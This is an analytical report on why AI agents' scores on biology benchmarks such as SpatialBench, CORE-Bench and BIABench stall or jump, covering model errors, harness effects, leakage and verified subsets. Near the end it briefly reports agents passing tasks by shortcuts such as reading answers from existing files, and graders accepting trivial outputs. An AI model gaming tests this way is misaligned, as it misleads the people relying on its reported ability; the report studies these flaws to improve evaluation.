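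These studies mostly compare scores with a model's size, computing power or training loss. Biology benchmarks compare scores across model releases, which also differ in later training and tools. So the debate supports the point about harsh graders, but scores that rise smoothly with computing power could still look jagged when plotted by release date.

### One mistake, many failed tasks

In May 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed to improve on SpatialBench, LatchBio asked scientists with years of experience in each measurement technology to read the agents' runs. The scientists found the same few mistakes across many tasks and in both companies' models.

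The most striking mistake was treating repeated measurements as independent evidence. In the task comparing male and female donors, both the Opus and GPT models counted each measurement spot as a separate person. The Opus models reported differences in 92–94% of genes and the GPT models in 94%, when the expected figure was 1.2%. An analyst would first have combined the measurements within each donor. A related task covered ten housekeeping genes, which carry out basic functions in nearly all cells and should not have differed between the sexes. The Opus models reported differences in all ten in every run, and the GPT models in nine or ten.

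The review found other recurring mistakes:

| Mistake | What the agent had to report | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a small gene panel with a method meant for whole-genome data | Correlation between two myelin genes | 0.31 | About −0.16 (GPT-5.5 and both Opus models) |
| Grouping cells without first correcting for differences between samples | Largest share of a cluster that comes from one time point | 0.375 | 0.97 to 0.995 (GPT models) |
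| Counting measurement beads as cells | Immature egg cells in ovary tissue | 850 | 1,237 to 3,463 (GPT models) |
| Taking any mix of neighboring cells for a diseased region | Increase in a damaged kidney region after injury | 6.9-fold | 2.0- to 4.2-fold (GPT models) |

The myelin result shows how a routine step can reverse a finding. The usual method divides each gene's reading by the total for the cell. This panel measured only 374 genes, and a few myelin genes accounted for much of the total. When one of them rose, the others' shares fell, so genes that rose together appeared to move in opposite directions. In scBench, LatchBio also saw agents apply whole-genome defaults to panels of 30 to 400 genes.

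One mistake can cause failures on several tasks. If a single misconception made a model fail 12 of SpatialBench's 159 tasks, correcting it could raise the score by up to 7.5 points at once, even if the model improved at nothing else. LatchBio's review does not count the tasks affected by each mistake, so the actual numbers are unknown. Some tasks may also contain two traps. A model that learns to avoid only one still fails those tasks, and the whole gain appears when a later model avoids both. New recurring errors can also lower scores, as when GPT-5.5 failed the myelin task that GPT-5.4 had usually passed.

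By September, one of these mistakes seemed to be becoming less common. LatchBio describes a task with several samples from each subject, in which Opus 5 treated the samples as independent and Fable 5.1 accounted for the link between them. In another task, both models identified pairs of measurements that would distort a comparison, but Opus 5 left them in and Fable 5.1 removed them.

Agents may often fail to use knowledge they have. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is distinct from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had knowledge they weren't applying. If this also causes many failures in spatial biology, a modest change in an agent's habits could raise its score considerably.

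### Gaps in difficulty and gaps between releases

Benchmark tasks are rarely spread evenly from easy to hard. A simple model from educational testing shows why this matters. It gives each agent an ability a and each task a difficulty d:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

If half the tasks have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 8, an agent with ability 1 scores 37%. Raising its ability to 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives scores of 48%, 52%, 63% and 87%. Each increase in ability is the same size, but one adds 4 points and another adds 23. The score stalls when the agent can already do most of the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones.

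BioMysteryBench has a divide of this kind. Anthropic measured four models at between 87.5% and 90.1% on the problems that human experts solved, and between 34.1% and 49.4% on the hard set. A benchmark made only of the easier set would have shown almost no difference between the models.

The timing of releases can also make scores stall and then jump, even if ability grows steadily. If models improve by 2 points a month, a model released after one month scores 2 points higher, and one released six months later scores another 12 points higher. Developers also use some models internally without releasing them. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic was using an early version of that model internally by February 24, 2026. In April, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores but did not release it generally. LatchBio's flat results in May therefore came from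 models that outsiders could use, when Anthropic had had a stronger one for more than two months. If the leap extended to spatial biology, the stall was partly due to outsiders' delayed access.

### Training for the test and leaked answers

Developers can also produce a jump by training a model on the kind of work a benchmark tests. FutureHouse did this with tasks from LAB-Bench. Its researchers built software that let open-source models use the same tools as human scientists, then trained the models to use them. With modest computing power, the models exceeded human performance on two tasks, researching the scientific literature and reasoning about DNA constructs. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) cites another experiment in which using more field-specific data late in training raised scores even on tasks considered emergent.

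A model trained on many spatial datasets should also do better on new ones, but a model trained on close copies of SpatialBench tasks might instead learn the benchmark's answer formats and the methods its graders favor. Competition on these benchmarks gives AI laboratories an incentive to train on such copies.

Leakage happens when a test's answers reach a model, either during training or through a web search. It does not always raise scores. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test on reading scientific charts, had appeared in the training data. Yet the model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on altered versions, so memorized answers probably contributed little. Anthropic dropped another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult replacements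 were hard to make.

LatchBio publishes only some SpatialBench tasks as examples, which limits leakage through training. Leakage could also happen through web searches. In August LatchBio found that Opus 5 made about one web search and opened about one web page per run, often enough to come across a study that used the same data. Anthropic lists no web-search tool for its scBench test, and its score for Opus 5 was within a point of LatchBio's. This suggests that searching added little, but the evidence is weak because an agent can also reach the web by running code.

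### Did general reasoning fix spatial biology?

LatchBio concluded from its May review that improvements in spatial biology were "unlikely to come from general reasoning gains alone". It expected progress to require explicit training in statistical design, the analysis steps for each technology and other specialist knowledge. Scores on the easier verified subset then rose from the equivalent of roughly 64% for Opus 4.7 in May to 72.5% for Opus 5 in July and 77.6% for Mythos 5.1 in September.

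Whether those gains contradict LatchBio depends on how the developers trained the models, and they have disclosed little. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data as a mix of public information, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, which leaves open whether it included biological data analysis. Workman said in a 2026 talk that, to LatchBio's knowledge, the coding models it used in mid-2025 had received no serious training on biology tasks. He said the AI laboratories were now "starting to catch up", but named no models. OpenAI released a separate life-sciences model in April, but that does not establish how Sol was trained.

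Anthropic says it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, yet the model outperformed Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic thinks general improvement is the likely reason. Biology scores could have risen for the same reason.

Opus 5's gains also make it unlikely that Anthropic trained it mainly for LatchBio's tests, since such training should have raised scores more on those tests than elsewhere. Compared with Opus 4.8, it gained 5.9 points on SpatialBench Verified and 2.4 on scBench, and it scored lower on EpiBench. It gained more on protein design (10.5 points), organic chemistry (11.2) and a test of laboratory protocols (16.1). Anthropic reports that the largest gains overall were in coding, computer use and long professional tasks. Broad training in biology could still have contributed to the gains on LatchBio's tests.

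LatchBio's judgment also grouped together two kinds of mistake. Counting 10,000 spots as 10,000 people is a basic statistical error, which better general reasoning could plausibly correct. Knowing that one egg cell can cover many measurement beads requires familiarity with a particular technology. LatchBio credited Opus 4.7's modest gain on scBench largely to steps suited to the specific laboratory kit, so specialist knowledge seems to matter, but a model could have learned it from manuals and papers in its ordinary training data.

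The later scores show that the May plateau was temporary, but they don't show whether general reasoning was enough to overcome it. LatchBio has a stake in the answer because it builds tasks for training.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the useful tests need results for individual tasks, or new tasks that no developer has seen:

| Test | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Grade each step of a long task as well as the final answer | Steady progress on the steps behind a sudden rise in passes points to multiplying errors |
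| Compare the newly passed tasks with the mistakes that used to fail them | Many tasks with the same former mistake point to a shared error |
| Give an older model a one-sentence hint | A large improvement means it had the knowledge but was not using it |
| Rerun the donor and bead tasks on newer models | Success on the donor tasks alone would favor better general reasoning, while success on both would leave room for specialist training |
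| Write new tasks for the same technology | Gains on the old tasks but not the new ones suggest training for the benchmark |
| Alter the details of published tasks without making them harder | A sharp fall in the score suggests leaked answers |

Scores outside biology could also help explain a jump. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on worked examples improved models within their field but made them worse outside it, so a rise in biology scores alongside a fall elsewhere would suggest specialist training. Specialist training might not leave a visible fall, though, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could restore the lost performance.

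A developer could run a more direct test by training two copies of the same model, one with biology tasks and one without, and comparing them on new spatial datasets.

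## How much of a score belongs to the harness rather than the model?

A score can also jump if the tester changes only the harness. In published comparisons, this has moved a model's score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 points. The effect depends on both the model and the tasks, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply.

### How a harness changes a result

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every published score depends on both the model and design decisions, including what text the model receives, which tools it can call, how the software reads its replies, and when a run restarts or ends.

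A harness's tools and instructions influence which method an agent tries. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses on a corrected version of the test. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and in 1% of runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. Agents that read a figure because they had given up on the original code were right only about half the time.

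The harness also has to parse the model's replies. In SpatialBench's plain harness, two of xAI's Grok models made more than 6,000 formatting errors, about seven per run, and used up steps correcting them. All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit came from these models, and every one of those runs failed. Workman and colleagues attribute the errors to the models rather than the instructions, but a harness that accepted looser formatting would have left more steps for the analysis.

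Memory matters on long tasks because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the software deleted the oldest tool results first when the record of a run grew too long. An agent that loses the result of an early quality check this way may have to repeat it. LatchBio found that Opus 5 often saves intermediate results in files and reloads them, which makes it less dependent on the record of the run.

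Time limits can discard finished work. In one CORE-Bench run, Opus 4.6 fixed a software fault and calculated the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected the answer.

Retries can raise a score by giving the agent information that a scientist analyzing new data would lack, since the scientist has no grader to reject the first answer. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long bioinformatics studies, includes a default message that the agent's last attempt scored too low, and testers can add the score. An agent with an independent 40% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 78% chance of passing at least once in three.

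Stopping rules can end a run too late or too early. In LatchBio's tests, three of Opus 5's runs lasted the full six hours because the agent was waiting for background jobs that never reported back. In *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), some runs ended too early because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, treated occasional empty replies from two other companies' models as finished turns. The researchers left those model-harness pairings out of their results.

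### One model in three harnesses

The SpatialBench developers ran Opus 4.5 in their plain harness, in Claude Code and in LatchBio's own agent software. The tasks and graders were the same each time:

| Task type | Plain harness | Claude Code | LatchBio's harness | Gain, plain to LatchBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (95% interval) | 38.4% (31.3–45.4) | 48.1% (40.9–55.3) | 61.7% (55.3–68.1) | 23.3 points |
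| Quality control | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% | 34.1 |
| Clustering | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 32.6 |
| Differential expression | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% | 26.9 |
| Dimensionality reduction | 51.1% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 24.5 |
| Cell typing | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% | 21.8 |
| Normalization | 61.9% | 52.4% | 73.8% | 11.9 |
| Spatial analysis | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 4.5 |

The full 23-point gain is well outside the margin of error, which is about 10 points if we treat the scores as independent samples. The 9.7-point gain from the plain harness to Claude Code is just inside that margin. A paired comparison would probably be more precise.

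Workman and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to tasks that need many steps and intermediate programming. Clustering fits this explanation, since most of its gain came with Claude Code, a general coding harness. Quality control improved mostly in LatchBio's harness. Those tasks depend on choosing cutoffs that suit the measurement technology, so specialist instructions or tools may have helped. But the intervals for single task types are wide, and the one for quality control in LatchBio's harness runs from 38% to 74%.

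LatchBio tested its own product on tasks it had written, and it ran only Opus 4.5 in that product. Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly improve an agent against a fixed benchmark can tailor its prompts, tools and time limits to that benchmark. The 61.7% could therefore overstate how well the product would do on new data. The Claude Code result is less open to this objection. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, gained even more from the switch to Claude Code, rising from 28.3% to 45.1%.

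These results make the SpatialBench record harder to interpret. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 in LatchBio's harness scored higher than the 57.6% that GPT-5.5 reached in May 2026 on a slightly different set of tasks. If the May tests used a harness closer to Claude Code than to the plain harness, about half of the 20-point rise between those dates could have come from the harness.

### When the choice made little difference

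In August 2026, LatchBio compared Opus 5 in Claude Code with the same model in Pi, another coding harness. The results matched in 87% of 508 pairs of runs, and neither harness had a clear advantage in the rest, but Pi cost about a quarter as much.

The agents behaved differently even though their accuracy was similar. Opus 5 wrote about 25,400 characters of reasoning per run in Claude Code and 8,800 in Pi. The extra reasoning helped on a task that involved counting the subtypes of a blood cell. In Pi, the agent divided the cells into too many groups, while in Claude Code it tested how stable the groups were and removed an artifact. On another task, the agent in Pi correctly reported that a gene was 19.6% specific to a cell type. In Claude Code, it calculated nearly the same figure, decided that contamination had distorted it, and reported 85%.

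This comparison is much narrower than the SpatialBench one, because both harnesses are capable coding tools. It doesn't show how Opus 5 would have done in the plain harness or in LatchBio's.

BIABench is a broader test by Pan and colleagues, who were not selling any of the products. They rebuilt its 16 bioimage analysis tasks, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria in microscope images, from published studies. Each result is scored from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the published data or an equivalent reference.

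GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across six harnesses, while six models run in a single harness scored from 0.51 to 0.65. On this benchmark, choosing among these harnesses mattered about as much as choosing among these models. The best harness also depended on the model. Replacing Sol with Opus 5 raised the score in DeepSeek Harness from 0.58 to 0.65 but lowered it in Claude Code from 0.65 to 0.63.

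BIABench found no general benefit from specializing harnesses for biology, in contrast to LatchBio's result with its own software. General-purpose harnesses had or tied for the best score on 14 of the 16 tasks. Some of the specialist tools are meant to work alongside a person, so running them alone may have put them at a disadvantage.

Chance also affected the results. Scores from three runs of the same agent on the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases. Differences between runs accounted for six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of agent did. A forecaster who saw only one run per harness could easily mistake luck for a better design.

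Pan and colleagues found that giving agents an expert's more detailed protocol instead of a biologist's short request raised the mean score by 0.01 or less. But with one model, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42.

### CORE-Bench and the gain that belongs to neither

Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's developers, described a case in which the harness determined whether a new model looked better or worse than the old one. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported these scores for Opus 4.5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, on the hardest version of the test:

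| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent but raised it by 36 points in Claude Code.

The table also shows why credit can't always be divided between the model and the harness. Starting with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model or only the harness lowers the score by 9 points, but changing both raises it by 27. Whichever change is made second therefore adds 36 points. Each 9-point fall represents four of the 45 tasks in a single run, so the falls may be due to chance, but the 36-point gains are too large for chance to explain.

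Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.5's better result, in Claude Code, also cost less. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a total of $87 for that result and at least $153 for the runs in which it scored 42%.

The score then rose again, from 78% to 95%, without another run. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the Claude Code harness, had pointed out grading errors, and Kapoor's team confirmed problems with nine tasks. Some questions allowed more than one valid reading, and some graders rejected tiny rounding differences. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand and removed one that was no longer reproducible. These problems were much less visible when the best agents scored about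 20%, because few agents got far enough to expose them. Of the rise from 42% to 95%, 36 points came with the change of harness and 17 with the corrections.

The harness gap for Opus 4.5 was much smaller when Nadgir and colleagues tested the model on a corrected set of 39 tasks, where it scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. Faulty tasks may therefore have caused part of the original gap, although the settings also differed. But the newer GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a gap of 44 points. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad harness.

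A harness can change which tasks a model solves even when the score stays the same. Opus 4.5 also scored 82.1% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, but its results in OpenCode and CORE-Agent differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one harness. Across all the models tested, more than half of the failures in CORE-Agent were wrong calculations, while failures in OpenCode were mostly timeouts, missing software or runs in which the agent gave up.

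### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

Larger benchmarks reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, but they leave the harness effect in place. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this limit by separating the sources of variation in scores from 22 benchmarks. For one benchmark, their formula for how reliably scores rank the underlying models is:

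reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T is the variation from some models suiting particular tasks, H is the variation from some models suiting particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking contained no error.

As the number of tasks grows, T/t and E/(t × h) approach zero, but H/h does not change. If M and H are equal, the reliability of a test in one harness cannot exceed 0.5. Four harnesses would raise that limit to 0.8.

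Hardy and colleagues analyzed nine benchmarks in detail. They found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the model-ranking reliabilities by no more than about 0.10.

The analysis of all nine benchmarks was inconclusive about whether models or harnesses contributed more to overall differences in performance. It found an 84% probability that harnesses had a greater effect than models on which tasks an agent solved. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Model rankings varied least between harnesses on CORE-Bench, so the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 was not typical even there.

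### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

Better models might need less help from their harnesses, and several studies support this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared advanced harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, the simple program that SpatialBench adapted, and found that the advanced harnesses helped weaker models more on a set of software repairs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores had less variation in their scores across seven harnesses.

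Bioinformatics provides an extreme example. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of steps that agents completed in ten standard analyses. Opus 4.5 completed between 93% and 100% of the steps in three harnesses. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, completed none in Codex CLI and 63% in OpenCode.

Some of this shrinkage is an effect of the scale. Suppose all the tasks on a benchmark are equally difficult and a better harness adds one unit of ability in the model from educational testing introduced earlier. The same improvement then has very different effects on the score:

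| Score in the simple harness | Score in the better harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

An agent that scores 95% has little room to improve, so a small gain from the harness is weak evidence of how much the harness would help on harder work. Opus 4.5 scores near the ceiling on BioAgent Bench.

Starace tested the question directly by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One harness alternated between reasoning and action, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness.

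On the easier tasks, Anthropic's stronger models were less sensitive to the harness, as predicted. The gap between scores in the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive. It scored 56% in its worst harness and 84% in its best. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder tasks was only 6 points, so not every leading model was this sensitive.

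The 28-point gap needs some caution because it excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's software interface. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The worst-performing harness for Opus also had different tools from the others, so its structure was not its only disadvantage. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have reduced their need for a separate plan.

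Other studies also found that the tasks matter. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models in which more capable models benefited less from a fuller harness on software repairs but more on open-ended programming. In *It's Not the Capability* (2026), a strict harness hurt one leading model and helped another more than it helped any other model tested.

The August test of Opus 5 is fairly good evidence that the choice of general coding harness now makes little difference to how the strongest models perform on short biology tasks. Its scores were far enough from 100% for a difference to show. The evidence is weaker for long tasks and specialist tools, where the harness could still have a large effect. Forecasters should not assume that harness effects will disappear as models improve.

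### Adding one retrieval tool

A single tool can make models of very different ability look almost equal. In a 2026 article for Anthropic, Luebbert describes VirBench, which tests whether agents can retrieve the right records from NCBI Virus, a public database of viral gene sequences. VirBench has 120 queries, and researchers checked the correct number of records for each by hand.

Without special tools, six agents had average accuracies from 16.9% to 91.3%. One query should have returned 266 Ebola sequences from the 2014 West African outbreak, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts at the same query. Many errors came from difficulty using the database rather than from the biology. Some of the database's filters work only on the website, so an agent using code has to combine several data services, download results page by page and apply the remaining filters itself.

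Luebbert's team wrote a program called gget virus that handles those steps. With access to it, every agent exceeded 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. Their answers also varied much less between runs.

The higher scores measure an easier task, because the agent now has to translate a request into a command instead of finding its way through the database. The original scores are more informative about the models' own ability, but the scores with the tool matter more for judging what people can accomplish with AI, since anyone with access to the tool benefits from it. A forecast based only on model releases would miss this kind of jump.

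Luebbert expects that future models may navigate the database without help, which would nearly eliminate the tool's advantage. Newer models had already improved substantially without the tool. A dedicated program could still be cheaper and easier to check.

### Effort and computing budgets

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model to show its full ability, and it often differs between models. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent two to three weeks of engineers' time adapting harnesses for two models and less on the others. METR therefore treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. Starace also cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

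Unequal effort can create a false plateau. If a tester spends months fitting a harness to an old model and then runs a new model in the same harness, the new model may show no improvement. Fitting the harness to the new model but not the old one can produce a false jump.

Larger computing budgets also allow more reasoning and more attempts, but the benefit varies. Opus 4.5 passed 26% of its one-step runs on SpatialBench and 50% of those with six or more steps. The tasks in the two groups may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the extra steps caused the higher pass rate. In BIABench, runs that scored below 0.1 took twice as long as successful ones. LatchBio describes two Opus 5 runs on the same gene-counting task. One passed in 24 minutes, while the other spent 103 minutes on further checks and failed.

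Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize the right answer. Pan and colleagues used the reference data to pick the best of three runs for each agent, and five of the six agents then came within 0.04 of one another. Neither the time taken nor a separate rating of the agent's methods reliably showed which result was correct. A best-of-several score therefore suits a forecast about users who can test their results, but it exaggerates what users can achieve if they have to trust the first answer.

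### Using scores in a forecast

A forecaster should attach each score to both the model and the harness, as in "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code", and record the tools, time limit and number of attempts. This matters most when comparing models tested by different groups. On SpatialBench, Opus 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 in both harnesses, but Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code scored 45.1%, compared with 38.4% for Opus 4.5 in the plain harness.

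Using the same harness for every model removes this error, but the choice of harness can still favor one model. A second comparison, with each model in its best harness, shows how far the strongest systems have advanced. If both comparisons show a jump, the model has probably improved. If only the second does, the improvement may depend on the new harness or on how well it suits the model. Starace recommends testing in at least one alternative harness, which would expose the most fragile results with modest extra effort.

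Anthropic and LatchBio tested Opus 5 on scBench with different harnesses and got scores within a point of each other. The harness is therefore unlikely to explain Opus 5's result, but this comparison doesn't show the same for the older models in the series.

A low score is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do with better tools or more effort. The gap between the score and the model's full ability is unknown. The one-sentence hints in LabBench showed that agents may already have knowledge they fail to use. A forecaster estimating a model's ability should therefore allow more room for error above the score than below it.

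This reading assumes the passes are genuine. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the original CORE-Bench that allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer from an existing file. An agent that passes this way can score higher than its ability warrants. The lower bound also applies to the model under good conditions, so a scientist using a poorly matched harness may get results below the published score.

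## What changes when a benchmark is cut to a verified subset?

A good agent in a good harness can still fail because the task is faulty. Benchmark builders therefore have people check the tasks, then keep only those that pass as a verified subset. This usually raises scores without any model improving, and it can also remove difficult tasks that were sound.

### Open questions and strict graders

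LatchBio found two kinds of fault in SpatialBench. Some questions left a decisive choice open, and some graders rejected valid answers.

A task on the aging brain has the first fault. The agent receives a mixed list of genes and splits it into two groups, one for activated microglia (the brain's immune cells) and one for inflamed oligodendrocytes (the cells that make myelin). It scores the cells, finds the oligodendrocytes within an "appropriate radius" of each microglia, and reports how closely the two scores rise and fall together at two ages. An expert who tried the task got very different numbers from the stored ones:

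| | Correlation at 4 weeks | Correlation at 90 weeks | Interpretation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | −0.17 | 0.32 | Link associated with age |
| Expert's answer | 0.29 | 0.14 | Link associated with age |

The prompt doesn't specify what radius to use, whether a gene can belong to both groups, how to normalize the readings or whether to pool tissue sections. LatchBio also questions whether the supplied data were sufficient to measure the 4-week correlation. An agent could make a defensible choice at every point and still fail. The expert's agreement with the intended interpretation, which LatchBio stresses, is weak support for it because the expert's own figures show a stronger link in the younger tissue.

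The second fault appears in the bone task mentioned earlier, which has three answer fields. The agent selects the quarter of measurement spots with the most COL1A1, a collagen gene, and calculates the correlation between two other bone genes in those spots. The expert found 735 spots and a correlation of 0.85, while the stored answer was 762 spots and a correlation of 0.62. Both answers support the conclusion that the genes are strongly active together. The expert noted that the correlation depends heavily on how the analyst normalizes the data, so the grader's tolerance was too narrow.

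Such a task is hard to repair. A symmetrical tolerance wide enough to accept 0.85 would also accept 0.39, a much weaker relationship. Naming the normalization method in the prompt would make the answer reproducible, but the agent would no longer have to choose a method. Grading only the conclusion would let agents pass by guessing. The builder has to decide which methods are valid, and sometimes that is clear. In the myelin task, an unsuitable normalization reversed the biological finding, so LatchBio was right to treat that choice as a mistake.

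Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* adds a third fault, wrong answers in the answer key. These can be common even in prominent tests. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post, quotes FutureHouse's review of that set of expert-level questions. The review found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

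### How LatchBio chose the 115 tasks

LatchBio tested SpatialBench by asking six expert scientists to solve its 159 tasks, about 26 each, using the same prompts and data as the agents. The scientists submitted an answer and the code behind it for each task, and LatchBio ran the existing graders on their submissions. The scientists passed 94 tasks, or 59.1%.

The experts' score is close to the 57.6% that GPT-5.5 scored on the same tasks, but it is a poor measure of human ability. The experts had a week, which meant five or six tasks a day, a pace LatchBio concluded was unrealistic. When LatchBio reviewed the failures, it found rushed work, analytical errors and weak questions.

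LatchBio then gave the 65 failed tasks to a larger pool of 28 experts, who each had about three tasks and two days to complete them. Every task went to someone new, who started from scratch. LatchBio also mixed in ten tasks that had passed in the first round, two for each measurement technology, as controls. The second group passed 21 of the 65 and 8 of the 10 controls. SpatialBench Verified consists of every task that passed in either round, for a total of 115, with 94 from the first round and 21 from the second.

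The two failed controls show that one failed attempt doesn't prove a task is faulty. They also give a rough estimate of how many sound tasks LatchBio discarded. If experts pass 80% of sound tasks at this stage, 21 passes imply about 26 sound tasks among the 65, so LatchBio discarded about 5. But the controls were tasks that someone had already managed, so they were probably easier than the sound tasks among the failures. If experts pass only half of the sound tasks among the 65, then 42 were sound and LatchBio discarded 21 of them, nearly half of everything it discarded.

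A pass is also limited evidence that a task is sound. Workman explains that "verified" means an independent expert could reach a passing answer from the prompt and data, not that the answer is the only correct one. An expert might pass an ambiguous task by happening to make the same unstated choice as its author. Allowing more attempts keeps more sound tasks in the subset, but it also makes such a lucky match more likely.

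Human attempts are also a poor way to find graders that are too lenient. An expert would easily pass the SpatialBench sample task whose answer is always zero, but an agent can also pass it without opening the data. The same *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* page quotes a study of agent benchmarks that found this kind of fault in τ-bench, where trivial states or fragments of text could count as correct answers. The study estimated that this overstated performance by 38%. Removing only the tasks that people fail therefore corrects only the errors that make scores too low.

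### What the arithmetic reveals about the dropped tasks

Scores rose by an average of 11.6 points when LatchBio cut the benchmark, and the models stayed in the same order. The size of the rise depends on two things:

rise = (share of tasks dropped) × (pass rate on kept tasks − pass rate on dropped tasks)

LatchBio dropped 44 of 159 tasks, or 27.7%. If all 44 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 115/159, or 72%, on the full set. A model at 57.6% would then have risen to 79.6% on the subset, a gain of 22 points. The actual average gain was about half that.

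GPT-5.5's score can show what happened instead, assuming that it gained the average 11.6 points:

| Tasks | Number | Pass rate | Equivalent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 159 | 57.6% | 91.6 |
| Kept | 115 | 69.2% | 79.6 |
| Dropped | 44 | 27% | 12.0 |

A model at this level passes about 27% of the tasks that LatchBio dropped, so 72% was not a true ceiling. Some of those tasks may be sound ones that the experts had too little time for. On others, the model may have made the same unstated choice as the task's author, which is plausible if both followed a common default. Lenient graders could also have accepted some wrong answers.

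The table also helps estimate how much of the models' failure in the May plateau came from flaws in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 failed the equivalent of 67 tasks. About 35 of those failures were on tasks that an expert had passed, so faulty questions of the kind LatchBio removed can explain at most about half. This fits LatchBio's review of the runs, which found real mistakes by the models, such as counting spots as donors.

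### Sound tasks that are too hard for the reviewers

Keeping only tasks that an expert solved within a few days removes both broken tasks and very difficult ones. The best models may differ most on the difficult tasks, and important scientific discoveries may depend on work that takes a specialist weeks. A verified score can therefore overstate how well a model performs on the hardest work in its field.

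BioMysteryBench shows how large this effect can be, because Anthropic kept the tasks that its experts failed. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions, each attempted by up to five experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and no expert solved any of the other 23. Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the first group and 23.5% on the second, which is 64.9% overall. If Anthropic had applied LatchBio's rule and dropped the 23 questions that no expert solved, the score would have risen by 12.5 points.

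That is almost the same as SpatialBench's rise, and the 23.5% is close to the pass rate on the tasks LatchBio dropped. Yet Anthropic had already removed four questions it judged to be broken and had good reasons to think the remaining 23 were sound. Removing either faulty tasks or hard ones could raise a score by about 12 points, so the rise alone doesn't show which kind was removed.

The case for dropping uncheckable tasks anyway is that their results carry little information. If no expert can reproduce the answer, a model may fail because the question is flawed or pass by luck. Impossible tasks also make progress look smaller. If a quarter of a benchmark can't be passed, a 10-point improvement on the rest raises the total score by only 7.5 points.

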